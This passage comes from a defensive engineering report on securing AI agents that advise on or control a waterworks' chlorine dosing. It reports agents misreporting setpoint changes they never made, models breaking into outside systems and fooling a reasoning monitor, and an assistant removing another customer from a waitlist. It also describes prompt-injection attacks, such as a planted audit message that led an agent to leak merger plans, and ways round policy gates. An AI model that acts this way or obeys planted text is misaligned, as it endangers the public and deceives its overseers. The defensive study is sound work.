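| Write access through a broker | Also make any change the broker allows, at the worst possible moment | Changes the broker doesn't allow | The broker, plus limits on every value the agent may write |
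| Direct access | Anything the controllers accept | None | Protection on every controller the agent can reach |

Exported data is usually enough for an agent that only advises. Read access through a broker makes sense when the agent has to diagnose a fault in progress, but it gives an attacker the live view that helped the agents in PLCBench. Read requests can also disrupt equipment. CISA's zero trust guide warns that ordinary network scanning may knock an old device offline, so the broker should limit which devices the agent can query and how often.

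The broker also has to distinguish reads from writes. With Modbus this is easy, because a firewall that inspects the contents of messages can refuse any request with a write code. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall must decrypt it first, which makes the firewall a valuable target. A read-only setting in the agent's software is weaker protection, because anyone who controls the agent's computer may be able to turn the setting off.

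The same product can fit more than one row of the table. AVEVA's PI System is a widely used historian. *Roadmap insights for AVEVA PI System and AVEVA PI Data Infrastructure* (Afshari, 2026) presents a server that gives language models access to all of the system's data, context and events. The agent would have only exported data if the works connected this server to the copy in the buffer, but it would have live read access if the server were connected to the plant's own historian. The slides also list "system configuration" among the uses of AI. An agent that can reconfigure the plant's historian might be able to corrupt the records that operators use to check its advice.

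Write access through a broker is harder to judge, because the risk depends on how strictly the broker checks each permitted change. NCSC says analytics and business systems should observe the plant and have no direct control over it. A hijacked agent with direct access could cause serious harm unless the safety system or another independent protection stopped it.

### What separation does not stop

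A hijacked agent could give the operator false advice, such as recommending a setpoint of 2.5 and inventing readings to support it. If its last 200 suggestions were good, the operator may not check this one. The safety system wouldn't intervene either, because 2.5 is below its limit. The operator's best defence is to check the readings on the operator screen, which gets its data from the plant, not the agent.

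**Leaked drawings.** A diode lets data out, so it does not stop secrets from leaking. CISA singles out network diagrams, logic diagrams and equipment inventories as information with lasting value to attackers. Old chlorine readings are of little use to an intruder, but a diagram showing that the dosing pump trips at 3 milligrams per litre could be useful for years. The setpoint agent needs the readings but not the diagram. A coding agent may need both, so the works should at least restrict where that agent can send data.

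Even a perfect diode would not stop the attack with the false service report, because an engineer bypasses the diode by carrying the coding agent's new control code to the engineering workstation on a laptop or USB stick.

CISA's zero trust guide calls removable media a significant route of attack on isolated systems. It recommends encryption, verified signatures and, where feasible, opening files in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. These measures can catch malware or a file that someone swapped in transit. They would not catch the wrong tank strength, because the engineer meant to load that program. Only a review of the code against the real tank would find the error.

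If the agent has access only to exported data, hijacking it can't cause an overdose unless a person acts on its output. This makes an overdose less likely, but how much less depends on how carefully that person checks the output.

### Cloud and local models

A plant can use a model in its supplier's data centre or run one on its own hardware. Many products are designed for the first option. For example, Siemens provides the AI and cloud infrastructure for the preview version of *Engineering Copilot TIA Standard*, an assistant for its PLC programming software. Each licence allows 2,000 pages of uploaded documents a month, enough for a small plant's complete set of drawings.

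Zentera argues that every prompt sent from a plant to a cloud model exports plant data. CISA advises operators not to share sensitive data with externally hosted AI models and warns that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments. An operator can ask the supplier where the model runs, how long it keeps prompts and whether it trains on them, but can't easily verify the answers.

According to All About Industries, Siemens designed its Industrial Copilot for Operations to run on an industrial computer at the plant, with no internet connection and all data stored locally.

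| | Cloud model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Plant data | Goes to the supplier with each prompt | Can stay on site |
| Choice of model | Can include the strongest commercial models | Usually smaller or open-weight models |
| Internet failure | Stops the agent | Need not affect the agent |
| Updates | The supplier makes them, sometimes without notice | The operator must install and test them |
| Prompt injection | Possible | Possible |

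Local hosting solves the problem of data custody. Zentera says it solves nothing else, but a hijacked agent with no internet connection also can't send drawings straight to an attacker. Local hosting doesn't prevent prompt injection. The false service report reaches a local model the same way it reaches a cloud model, and the local model may be easier to fool. In the competition rerun, attacks worked far more often against a large open-weight model than against the best commercial one.

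Operators may also wrongly assume that a local model is safely placed. A plant might put one on the control network because no data leaves the site, and then let it write setpoints. A cloud model that receives only exported data is safer for the chlorine dose than a local model with a route to the PLC, though the local model is safer for the plant's secrets. Operators worried about both could run a local model on the office side of the diode.

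### Remote support and small utilities

Separation is hardest to maintain when something breaks. If a dosing controller fails on a Sunday, the supplier can log in within minutes or send an engineer who arrives on Monday. WaterISAC's *CISA Guidance*, a notice from the water sector's security information centre, stresses the risks of broad network access at utilities with scattered sites and outside contractors. Those utilities may also need remote access most. NCSC recommends switching such connections on only when someone needs them. A link open for two hours a week is closed about 99% of the time. Planted text in the supplier's files could still hijack an agent on the supplier's laptop during those two hours, so someone at the works should watch the session.

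Cloud-dependent products create similar pressure, since each one needs a justified exception to the firewall rules. CISA's zero trust guide offers a compromise for security software, in which a server in the buffer network downloads updates and passes them on, so no plant computer has to contact the supplier. The same arrangement could also suit a local AI model.

Small utilities may also struggle with the cost and the work. Ginter writes in *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* that NCSC's principles are designed for medium-sized and large sites. The article appears on the website of Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways and would benefit if more sites bought them. NCSC describes the principles as goals rather than minimum requirements and accepts that organisations with limited resources can't do everything at once.

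A small works can get much of the benefit without a diode. Its SCADA computer could send a file of readings every hour to a spare computer in a buffer network, through a firewall that blocks all connections from the office. Someone would have to keep the firewall up to date and check regularly that it still blocks those connections. If that is too much, an operator could export a spreadsheet once a week, which is enough for an agent that looks for seasonal changes in chlorine demand.

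## Limiting an agent's actions with rules outside the model

An agent that acts, rather than only advising, needs a path to the plant's equipment. If the example waterworks lets its setpoint agent change the chlorine setpoint itself instead of sending the operator a note, the waterworks needs a limit on those changes that still holds when an attacker controls the agent.

### Why rules in the prompt are not a security boundary

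The easiest option is to add a rule to the agent's standing instructions, such as "never set chlorine above 1.2 milligrams per litre". The model will usually comply. But it reads that rule in the same input as any text an attacker has planted, so a successful injection can alter the rule too, as *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) points out.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules that an agent is merely instructed to follow "Pretty Please" policies, and advises against relying on them where software can enforce the same limit. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent was instructed not to leak data. The agent then read a planted message that presented the leak as part of a mandatory compliance audit, and it emailed top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. Five trials is a small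 sample, but five failures in a row would be unlikely if the true failure rate were below about 55%.

A policy gate is ordinary, predictable software between the agent and its tools. The model proposes an action, and the gate allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. The gate receives only a few fixed fields, such as a setpoint name and a number, so it doesn't have to interpret emails or manuals. Jing (2026) also notes in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* that a gate checks the action and not the intention behind it, so each action has one correct answer under the rules, and engineers can trace every wrong answer to a defect.

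### One setpoint request, check by check

At noon on a warm day, the agent asks to raise the chlorine setpoint from 1.0 to 1.1 milligrams per litre. The limits below are invented, but a process engineer could set real ones in the same form.

```
REQUEST   agent: setpoint-agent
          target: chlorine setpoint     new value: 1.1

Read the current setpoint from the PLC (1.0).
If any check cannot finish                            -> REFUSE

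1. Login key does not belong to setpoint-agent        -> REFUSE
2. Permission is over 15 minutes old, already used,
   or names another task                              -> REFUSE
3. Target is not on the list [chlorine setpoint]      -> REFUSE
4. New value is below 0.8 or above 1.2                -> REFUSE
5. Change is more than 0.1, today's changes would
   total more than 0.2, or the last change was
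   less than 60 minutes ago                           -> REFUSE
6. Analyser is faulty, pump is under repair, or an
   operator moved the setpoint in the last 2 hours    -> REFUSE
7. Untrusted text influenced the request              -> ASK OPERATOR
8. Otherwise write 1.1, read it back and record it    -> ALLOW
```

This request passes because the agent based it only on the historian's readings. A hijacked agent that asks for 2.5 fails check 4, and one that tries to change the stored tank strength fails check 3.

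Checks 4 and 5 are both necessary. Without the range, an attacker could raise the chlorine target by 0.2 a day and reach 2.5 on the eighth day. Without the limits on the rate of change, the attacker could swing the target between 0.8 and 1.2 every few seconds. With both in place, even an attacker in full control of the agent can only set the target between 0.8 and 1.2.

That guarantee holds only if the gate is the agent's only route to the PLC, so the firewall has to block any command the agent sends to the PLC directly. In the risk calculation for the works, the gate would probably share the factor of 10 allowed for control-system limits, however good its code is.

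The works also has to decide who may change the limits. *If Agents Were Angels* proposes two tiers, in which the owner of the data sets the outer limits and the policy for a particular agent can only narrow them. The process engineer would set the range of 0.8 to 1.2. Whoever configures the agent could narrow that range, for example to 0.9 to 1.1, but could not widen it.

### Identity and least privilege

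Check 1 requires the agent to have its own account. If it used an engineer's account, the gate could not distinguish between them, and the works could not block the agent without also blocking the engineer. But a separate account does not reveal a hijack, because a hijacked agent still logs in with its own valid key.

Short-lived permissions make those credentials less useful to an attacker. Jing's gate is stricter than the 15-minute limit in check 2. After an approval, it issues a single-use credential for one exact action, including the object and every argument. If an attacker replays the request or changes a value from 1.1 to 1.2, the request fails.

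Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its current job needs. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) applies this to an assistant for PLC programming that was tried on a small sorting machine with a Mitsubishi controller. The assistant has four levels of tool access. At the lowest, it can only write text. At the second, it displays code when the engineer asks. At the third, the engineer can have the code compiled and see the errors.

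*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes a system that ties each agent's permissions to its task on shared computing clusters. Each agent gets a profile of the files, network addresses and tools its task requires, and monitoring software compares its behaviour with that profile about once a second. The profiles alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%. The attacks that the profiles missed suggest how hard it is to describe a broad task precisely. The system also acts only after an agent has begun to misbehave. That may be soon enough to stop a large data theft, but a command that opens a valve has to be blocked before it is sent.

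### A gate on a real plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested a similar gate on working equipment at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant dries air for a test chamber, and several research groups use it every day. A PLC runs its commercial equipment. The gate checked whether the run allowed the requested setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently written a value to the plant. It then limited the size of each change, the hourly change and the cumulative change, and enforced a waiting time between changes.

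Agents tried to bring the humidity or temperature into a target band in 14 runs and succeeded in 12. Joo and Kim can't tell whether the target was within reach in the other two, so it is unclear how many tasks failed because of the gate, but the number is at most two. The gate refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands (41%). Fifteen were for a setpoint that was not allowed in that run, nine exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step.

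The agents made forbidden requests even though nobody was attacking them. Most of these requests were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's notes advise operators to adjust together with a setpoint the agents were allowed to change. Joo and Kim had not told the agents which setpoint they could change, so the agents had to learn it from refusals. A hijacked agent could find the limits in the same way. It therefore makes sense to stop an agent after several refusals and alert someone, as Joo and Kim did after five in a row.

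The agents' reports were unreliable. In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent sent no commands for over three hours while reporting five changes. To find out what happened, an operator should read the gate's record rather than the agent's summary.

Agents have exceeded their limits in more serious ways without an attacker. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that several of its models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises that a set-up error had connected to the internet. It attributed this partly to recklessness in pursuing the assigned task. In October the company reported more unintended actions, some on government websites, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports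 in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. ASD (2026) described a more everyday case, in which an assistant removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a class.

### Designs that limit what planted text can reach

A gate checks requests after the model has made them. Other defences change how the agent works so that planted text has less influence on its requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six such designs, and the false service report attack shows how the main ones differ. The maintenance agent has to read the contractor's report and file a work order with the new tank strength. An ordinary agent reads the report before it decides what to do.

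The agent fixes its plan before it opens the report by listing its actions: read the file, find the strength, and file a work order. Ordinary software then allows only those actions. Text in the report can't make the agent send an email or change a setpoint, but it can still affect what the agent writes in the work order.

An agent can be split into two models. The first plans and uses tools but never sees the report. The second reads the report but has no tools. Its answer is stored in a named variable, such as STRENGTH, which the first model can pass to a tool without seeing its value. Ordinary software inserts the value when the tool runs. Text planted in the report can hijack the second model but can't make it use tools.

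**Writing a program.** The planning model can also turn the whole task into a short program, which ordinary software then runs:

```
report   = read_file("service_report.pdf")
STRENGTH = reader_model("find grams per litre", report)
file_work_order("update tank strength", STRENGTH)
```

Debenedetti and colleagues built this design in 2025 as CaMeL, which uses only the user's request to work out the steps and where data may flow. At each tool call, it checks whether that tool may receive the data.

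The other three designs suit narrower jobs. In one, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions, such as "show the chlorine trend", and never sees the results, so nothing in them can affect it, but it can't analyze them either. In another, a separate model reads each document and returns only a number or a yes or no, so one doctored report can't affect how the agent reads the rest. The last removes the user's words from the input before the model answers, which mainly helps against malicious users.

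All of these designs make an agent less flexible. That matters little for a routine work order, but a fixed plan works poorly for finding the cause of an alarm, because the agent chooses each step based on what it has just read.

They also share a weakness in that they don't check whether the data is true. If the report falsely gives the strength as 25 grams per litre, the program above still runs as planned and files a work order for that figure.

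### Tracking where each value came from

The works could close that gap by labelling the number with its source. The 25 would carry the label "contractor", and a rule in the gate could accept a new tank strength only if it carried the label "laboratory". The gate would then refuse the change or send it to a person, even though the number looks normal. Security researchers call this taint tracking or information-flow control. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, places CaMeL in this tradition with FIDES, a 2025 system that labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness.

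The rules can depend on combinations of labels. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* includes a rule that lets an agent read any file but blocks outgoing email once both untrusted text and sensitive data have entered the agent's context. Under this rule, an agent at the works could read a contractor's email and a control drawing, but it couldn't send email after reading both.

In an ordinary program, tracking is fairly mechanical because a value moves from one memory location to another. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) sets out three reasons why it is harder with a language model:

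- The model rewrites what it reads. A report that says the solution is "a fifth of its usual strength" may become the number 25, with no text in common.
- Text can influence which action the model chooses without appearing anywhere in the request.
- A value may return much later from storage, after its label has been lost.

The works would lose the label in this last way if its work orders had no field for origin.

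A cautious tracker deals with the first two problems by giving each output the labels of everything the model has read. But almost every output then ends up labeled untrusted, an effect known as label creep. After reading one contractor's email, the setpoint agent would have to ask the operator about every request, including those based only on historian data, and the operator would soon stop reading them.

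*Sightline* (2026) tries to remove the surplus labels by estimating which inputs influenced an output. The test used 120 tool-call turns recorded from an agent that was under attack and ran on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Sightline removed more label creep than any of the seven alternatives, and significantly more than six of them. Under a rule that blocks any consequential action with an untrusted label, none of the 34 attack calls got through. With so few calls, the true rate of attacks getting through could still be as high as 9%, by the rule of three. Estimating influence also gives weaker assurance than a label that software never drops.

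### How the defences compare in tests

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) make the most direct comparison of defences in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. They gave agents 13 office and plant tasks and 12 tools, one of which changed an actuator's setpoint, and attacked them by planting instructions in the material they read. The agents used two small open models, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The researchers tested each defence with 156 attacks per model and 78 runs without an attack.

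In the table, "marking" means labelling untrusted text so the model can recognise it. The detector is the same model, prompted to look for injections. The strictest gate allowed only the actions and arguments that the user's task required.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, small model | Attacks that succeeded, larger model | Ordinary tasks completed, small model | Ordinary tasks completed, larger model |
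|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Rules in the prompt | 65% | 55% | 59% | 100% |
| Rules and marking | 42% | 40% | 54% | 100% |
| Marking and detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| Gate: list of allowed tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Gate: careful checks on arguments | 9% | 22% | 68% | 95% |
| Gate: only what the task needs | 1% | 8% | 71% | 99% |
| Strictest gate, marking and detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

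A list of allowed tools is weak protection, since an agent with permission to change a setpoint can set it to any value. The strictest gate did not measurably reduce the number of tasks the larger model completed. It helped with the smaller model, because without a gate that model took unauthorised actions of its own in 40% of the ordinary runs.

On the larger model, 0% of attacks got past the detector and 8% got past the strictest gate. All 14 attacks that passed the gate, across both models, came from one task, in which the planted text made the agent write a false statement about pressure in a report it was allowed to write. The gate's remaining weakness is therefore a known type of action. The detector's 0% result, however, applies only to a fixed set of attacks, and Aljumaily and colleagues did not test it against attackers who could adapt to it.

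The gate's permissions also matched the definition of an authorised action that the testers used for scoring, which partly guaranteed its near-perfect result on the other tasks. A real gate would lack this advantage because plant operators have to write their own rules and will miss some.

Aljumaily and colleagues cite a success rate of 77% for CaMeL on the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of office agents, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. Losing seven percentage points is reasonable in exchange for a proof of security. But the proof only covers where data may go and which actions it may trigger, so a contractor's figure could still be false.

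Combining origin tracking with a gate should help most with false reports and similar permitted actions. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, an attacker who fully controlled the model caused average harm of 0.69 on a ten-point scale against the strictest gate. Having a person review requests influenced by untrusted text reduced this to 0.26. That figure depends on assumptions about how often a reviewer notices a bad request, and nobody has tested this combination with a real model.

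### Where gates fail

**Permitted values can be harmful together.** Suppose the works installs a standby dosing pump with its own setpoint, and the gate caps each pump at 1.2 milligrams per litre. A hijacked agent that runs both pumps at the cap doses the water at 2.4 milligrams per litre, or about 1.9 after each pump's 20% correction. Each request passes every check, and the safety system doesn't act below 3, so the gate also needs a rule on the total dose.

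*Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models propose sets of security measures for a network gateway, and a fixed program rejects any set whose members conflict. The system activated no conflicting set in runs of up to 1,000 decisions. But its catalogue has only ten measures, which form 45 pairs. A plant with 200 writable values has 19,900 pairs, and nobody will review them all. The plant's hazard study is a good starting point for choosing which to check, since it already lists the combinations that lead to accidents.

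Limits on equipment also do little to show whether the process itself is working. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a mirror-coating machine, with the agent's capabilities bounded "by construction rather than by instruction". The machine's interlocks apply equally to the agent and the operator panels. But that safety layer has no model of the coating process, so the researchers judge each mirror separately, using measurements that the agent can't alter. Check 6 at the works needs the same precaution, because an agent allowed to replace a drifting sensor's value could make a faulty analyser appear to be working.

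**Rules can be wrong or missing.** If an engineer types 12 instead of 1.2 as the upper limit, the gate will enforce 12. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, removing a fifth of the rules at random raised the average harm from 0.69 to 1.62, and removing two fifths raised it to 3.21.

Jing introduced 50 faults, one at a time, into the logic of a gate that had given the right answer in all 61 cases of a fixed test. A larger set of tests caught 46 of the faults, and three of the other four revealed blind spots, including a list of privileged programs that left out a common one. A plant could do the same with little effort by raising the 1.2 limit in a copy of its gate and checking that some test fails.

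**Gates have bugs.** When Jing's gate received a command with broken syntax, an error in its code hid the failure and passed on an empty list of targets. The gate had no targets to check, so it did not refuse the command. Jing fixed it to refuse any input it cannot read, the same principle as the line above check 1 in the waterworks example. A similar bug in the waterworks gate might let through a setpoint written as "2,5", with a comma, because the software would find no number to compare with 1.2.

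Attackers look for such differences in form. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 working variations on their attacks, such as a setpoint sent as text instead of a number. A gate with simple argument checks would let through 18 of the 33, one with careful checks would let through 6, and the strictest gate would let through 1. The simple and careful checks performed about equally against attackers who didn't vary the form, so an ordinary test would not have shown which was better.

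**General tools make narrow permissions ineffective.** A command shell lets an agent run almost any program, so permission to use it amounts to permission to do whatever the computer can do. A gate can inspect each command, but a command may give only the name of a harmful script. Jing had the gate read the scripts' contents as well. In tests, 25 of 65 scripts had effects that the rules forbade when the gate was off, and none did when it was on. All eight harmless scripts still ran with the gate on.

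That is a good result for a difficult job, but this gate can't follow a value from one statement to the next or detect effects outside the file system, such as a Modbus message that changes a pump rate. A plant is much better off with an agent that has one function for requesting a setpoint and no shell. A coding agent that needs a shell to test its work should run on a computer with no route to any controller.

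Even when agents have no shell access, a gate works better for some than for others. Aljumaily and colleagues note that setpoints and configuration changes take a limited set of forms, which makes fixed rules practical. PLC code isn't limited in this way. A gate can restrict which project files a coding agent opens and stop it from loading a program, but a range check can't detect that 200 lines of new logic leave out the 20% cap.

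### Training and classifiers

Developers also try to make the model itself harder to hijack. They train it on examples of injections, or add a classifier, which is a second model that checks incoming text for attacks or proposed actions for danger. These measures account for much of the difference in published attack rates between the best and worst models, and an operator can get them without writing any rules.

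Defences that rely on the model itself to resist malicious instructions give no guarantee, and their record against determined attackers is poor. Marking untrusted text cut the success rate of attacks on GPT models from more than 50% to less than 2% in its developers' own test. But Aljumaily and colleagues cite later work in which adaptive attackers broke 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the problem to image recognition, where researchers have failed for over a decade to make models reliably resist deliberately altered pictures.

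A classifier can be placed at the same point as a gate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that watches for models trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a gate that compares a number with a fixed limit, a classifier makes a judgement, which an attacker or the agent itself can influence. When Anthropic replayed its security incidents, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the most serious one because it accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated.

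Classifiers are still worth having, particularly for what a gate can't check, such as a false sentence in a shift report. In the simulation, adding marking and a detector to the strictest gate cut the success rate of a single attack from 3.9% to 0.3%, but made no difference against a fully compromised model. These additions can also interfere with ordinary work. In the real tests, the smaller model completed 71% of its tasks with the gate alone and 44% with all three defences.

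In the works' risk calculation, a classifier that halves the hijack rate also halves the expected number of accidents. The operator would have to measure that benefit again with every new model and every new kind of attack, whereas the limit of 1.2 stays in force until an engineer changes it.

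## Testing and approving what an agent produces

A policy gate can't evaluate a whole program of control logic, but the example waterworks can test a coding agent's program for days before loading it into the PLC.

Suppose the coding agent prepares an updated dosing program after a delivery of hypochlorite, and an attacker has influenced its work. The program might store the false tank strength of 25 grams per litre, or leave out the 20% cap on the chlorine correction. It might also contain dormant logic that behaves normally until a certain day and then runs the pump at full speed. The works would make these checks in order:

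| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the running program | The missing cap, and any other change nobody requested | A wrong number in a requested change |
| Compilation | Wrong names, wrong data types, blocks that don't fit the project | A valid program that does the wrong thing |
| Static checks of the text | Outputs that no logic sets, known dangerous patterns | Most faults that appear only when the program runs |
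| Formal verification | Any breach of a stated rule, including by dormant logic | Harm that no rule mentions, and code the tool can't analyse |
| Simulation | Wrong behaviour in the situations tested | Dormant logic that the test doesn't trigger |
| Real PLC with a simulated process | Differences in timing and hardware | Differences between the simulated process and the real one |
| Signed release | A file that someone altered after testing | Any fault that the tests missed |
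| Loading by an authorised person | The wrong PLC, the wrong moment, an unsigned file | A harmful program whose paperwork is in order |

### Comparing, compiling and checking the text

Comparing the agent's program with the one in the PLC takes little effort and is often the most useful check. If the works asked only for a new tank strength, one line should differ, and a missing cap would appear as a second difference. Engineers should read the old program from the PLC itself, because a hijacked agent may also have changed the copy in the project folder.

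The comparison must include the contents of function blocks, the reusable pieces of logic from which engineers build programs. *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs using ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) examined a public set of 30 malicious programs for a water treatment process. One function block in the set appeared only to test whether two numbers were equal, but it also started an endless loop when its input was 12, which would keep the PLC from finishing its scan. Existing verification tools for this type of program discarded the contents of such blocks, so they could not distinguish the malicious programs from the harmless ones.

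A program that compiles can still be badly wrong. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaPLC*, measured what each check adds when a coding agent can use the results to repair its work. The team, from the manufacturers Midea and KUKA, had the agent write 65 sections of control logic that had to fit into existing projects. They ran each program alongside a hidden correct version and scored how well the outputs matched. These are the results with the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash:

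| Checks available to the agent | Programs that compiled | Output score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 |
| Review against the written requirements | 70.8% | 30.3 |
| Review and compilation | 83.1% | 43.7 |
| Review, compilation and running with test inputs | 84.6% | 54.1 |

Running the programs hardly changed how many compiled, but it raised the output score by 10 points. In one case from a coking refinery, a program compiled but responded to low flow by applying 2,500, the setting for a faulty sensor, instead of 500. The agent found the error by forcing a low flow in the test. Even with every check, 24% of the outputs examined had wrong values.

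Checking only the text of generated code gives little evidence of how the code behaves. Tu and colleagues compared three earlier systems, which all scored between 72 and 76 on whether the text contained the expected elements. LLM4PLC (2024) had the highest text score of the three but the lowest output score. Text checks still suit some narrow faults, such as a protocol that doesn't match the maker of the controller, which *Real Package, Wrong Controller* (2026) deals with.

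### Stating what the pump may do

A formal verifier analyses a program mathematically. It treats every sensor value as possible in each scan and searches for a sequence of scans that breaks a rule. If it finds one, engineers get the exact inputs that cause the fault. If it proves that no such sequence exists, the rule holds however long the program runs.

For the dosing pump, an engineer might start with two rules:

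```
Rule 1   Whenever the pump is on, its rate is within 20% of
         flow × setpoint ÷ stored tank strength.

Rule 2   Whenever the pump is on, its rate is at most
         1.5 × flow ÷ 125.
```

Rule 1 catches the missing cap. It also catches the dormant logic, because the verifier can check that logic before the day it would start. But a program with the false tank strength passes, because the rule relies on the same false number. That program runs the pump at 16 litres an hour, four times the intended dose.

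Rule 2 catches this error because the 125 it uses comes from a laboratory measurement. The rule limits the pump to 6 litres an hour at the usual flow. A correct program stays below that limit if it accepts setpoints only up to 1.2 milligrams per litre, since even with the full 20% correction the dose is 1.44 milligrams per litre. The works must keep the rule where the agent can't edit it, or a hijacked agent could change both copies of the number.

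Harmful programs could still pass both rules. A program that switched the pump off every night would pass because the rules apply only when the pump is on. Another program could replace the flow reading in the PLC's memory with 2,000. The pump would then deliver more than three times the intended dose, but the program would pass because the pump's rate would be correct for the false flow. To prevent this, the rules would have to use the meter's original signal instead of the program's copy. A verifier proves only that a program follows the rules, so the engineer has to think of each harm in advance. The plant's hazard study is a good source of rules.

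Letting the agent write the properties its code is checked against makes this worse. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a program from Agents4PLC, an earlier system that generates both the code and the properties. The program had to pass a workpiece from one device to another. It kept the first device from letting go until the second confirmed receipt, but the second could confirm only after the first had let go. The generated properties contained the same misunderstanding, so the program passed its checks and then waited forever.

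People also write faulty specifications. Tu and colleagues reused 117 tasks from Agents4PLC and had to revise 53 of them to fix errors such as wrong constants, contradictions and unclear requirements. A plant's own specifications may be better, but engineers should review them as carefully as the code.

Verifiers also have technical limits. In Tu and colleagues' tests, the tool's results were inconclusive for all 174 properties of programs that used a common type of timer. Dantas and colleagues' method found all 30 malicious programs in the public set. On a larger set based on a water treatment testbed, it found 149 of 150, but only in a mode that approximates code it can't translate exactly. Its strict mode found 75. When a later version of that set added harder arithmetic, detection fell to 73 of 150. The works should treat an inconclusive result as a failed check until an engineer has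 examined the program another way.

### Running the program on a simulated plant

Simulation connects the program to a model of the equipment, so each command affects the next sensor reading. Kim and colleagues built 100 simulation tasks based on industrial PLC projects, then varied the starting state, response times and other conditions to create 473 cases. In one type of failure, the program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the workpiece, even though the commands came in the right order.

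In Kim and colleagues' simulations, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84% of both easy and medium cases but only 25% of hard ones, in which separate jobs shared equipment. Its programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard cases that involved positioning machinery. A basic check of format and connections helped little, as 37% of the cases whose programs passed it ended in a failed task, a safety violation or both. Controlling a single dosing pump is probably closer to an easy case, while controlling several pumps that share a tank and a supply line could be much harder. The researchers did not compare their simulated equipment with real machines, and newer models may do better.

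Kim and colleagues also tested four systems that feed the results of automated checks back to the model, including SemaPLC. None improved results consistently. This seems to conflict with Tu and colleagues' finding that SemaPLC, their system, beat its predecessors with all seven models they tried, but its advantage was largest with weaker models. In their tests with GPT-5.5, the model Kim and colleagues used for all four systems, SemaPLC scored 65.4 and Agents4PLC scored 63.6. Kim and colleagues also had to adapt the systems to their benchmark, which may have affected the results. A plant that already uses a strong model shouldn't count on automated repair to make its code safe.

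Simulation is particularly weak against an attacker, who can choose a trigger that never occurs in a short test. Verification covers that case better, but simulation can analyse timers that a verifier cannot handle, so the plant needs both.

Engineers can then load the program into a spare PLC of the same model and connect it to a simulated process, as Zhou and colleagues did in PLCBench. The works should judge the result from the process records, as in PLCBench, not from the agent's report. Testing on the real controller matters because the same program can behave slightly differently on another platform. When Kim and colleagues compared two ways of running PLC programs in software, the detailed records differed in 18 of 5,570 paired runs, though the verdicts on success and safety matched in every pair.

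Testing takes time, but coding agents may save some during development. Tu and colleagues report that agents cut PLC development time by an average of 45% in several internal projects. A typical custom project takes one person about a month, so agents would save roughly two weeks, and the works could use part of that time for tests.

### Signing and loading the program

A signature ties the test results to one exact file. After the last test, a release computer that the agent can't reach calculates a fingerprint of the file and signs that fingerprint. If anyone changes even one character, the fingerprint no longer matches. Similarly, in SemaPLC any edit cancels all earlier results, and the delivered file must match the version that compiled. A signature doesn't show that the tests were good enough, and it gives no protection if a hijacked agent can reach the signing key. An intruder released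 altered software using only Cline's publishing key.

An authorised engineer then loads the signed file during a planned period, with the old program ready to restore, and someone samples the water afterwards. CISA suggests putting AI recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process, which should already record who requested a change and how to reverse it. For agents, the works should also require that a person make the request, because the work order in the service-report attack did not come from one.

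No published test appears to show how often a hijacked coding agent could get harmful control logic past all these checks. Tu et al. and Kim et al. measured unintentional errors, and Dantas et al. tested harmful logic that researchers had planted.

### What approvers miss

If no rule covers the tank strength, the engineer who approves the change may be the last person able to stop the false value. Studies of people who supervise agents suggest this protection is weak. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when very confident. Many carried out general checks that could not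 have revealed the problem.

An incorrect value for a tank's strength produces no error message. By the time the program reaches the approver, it has compiled and may have passed several tests, which could make the approver less careful.

People also approve actions they can see are outside the task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these seven, or 32% when a fairly harmless call to the airport is excluded.

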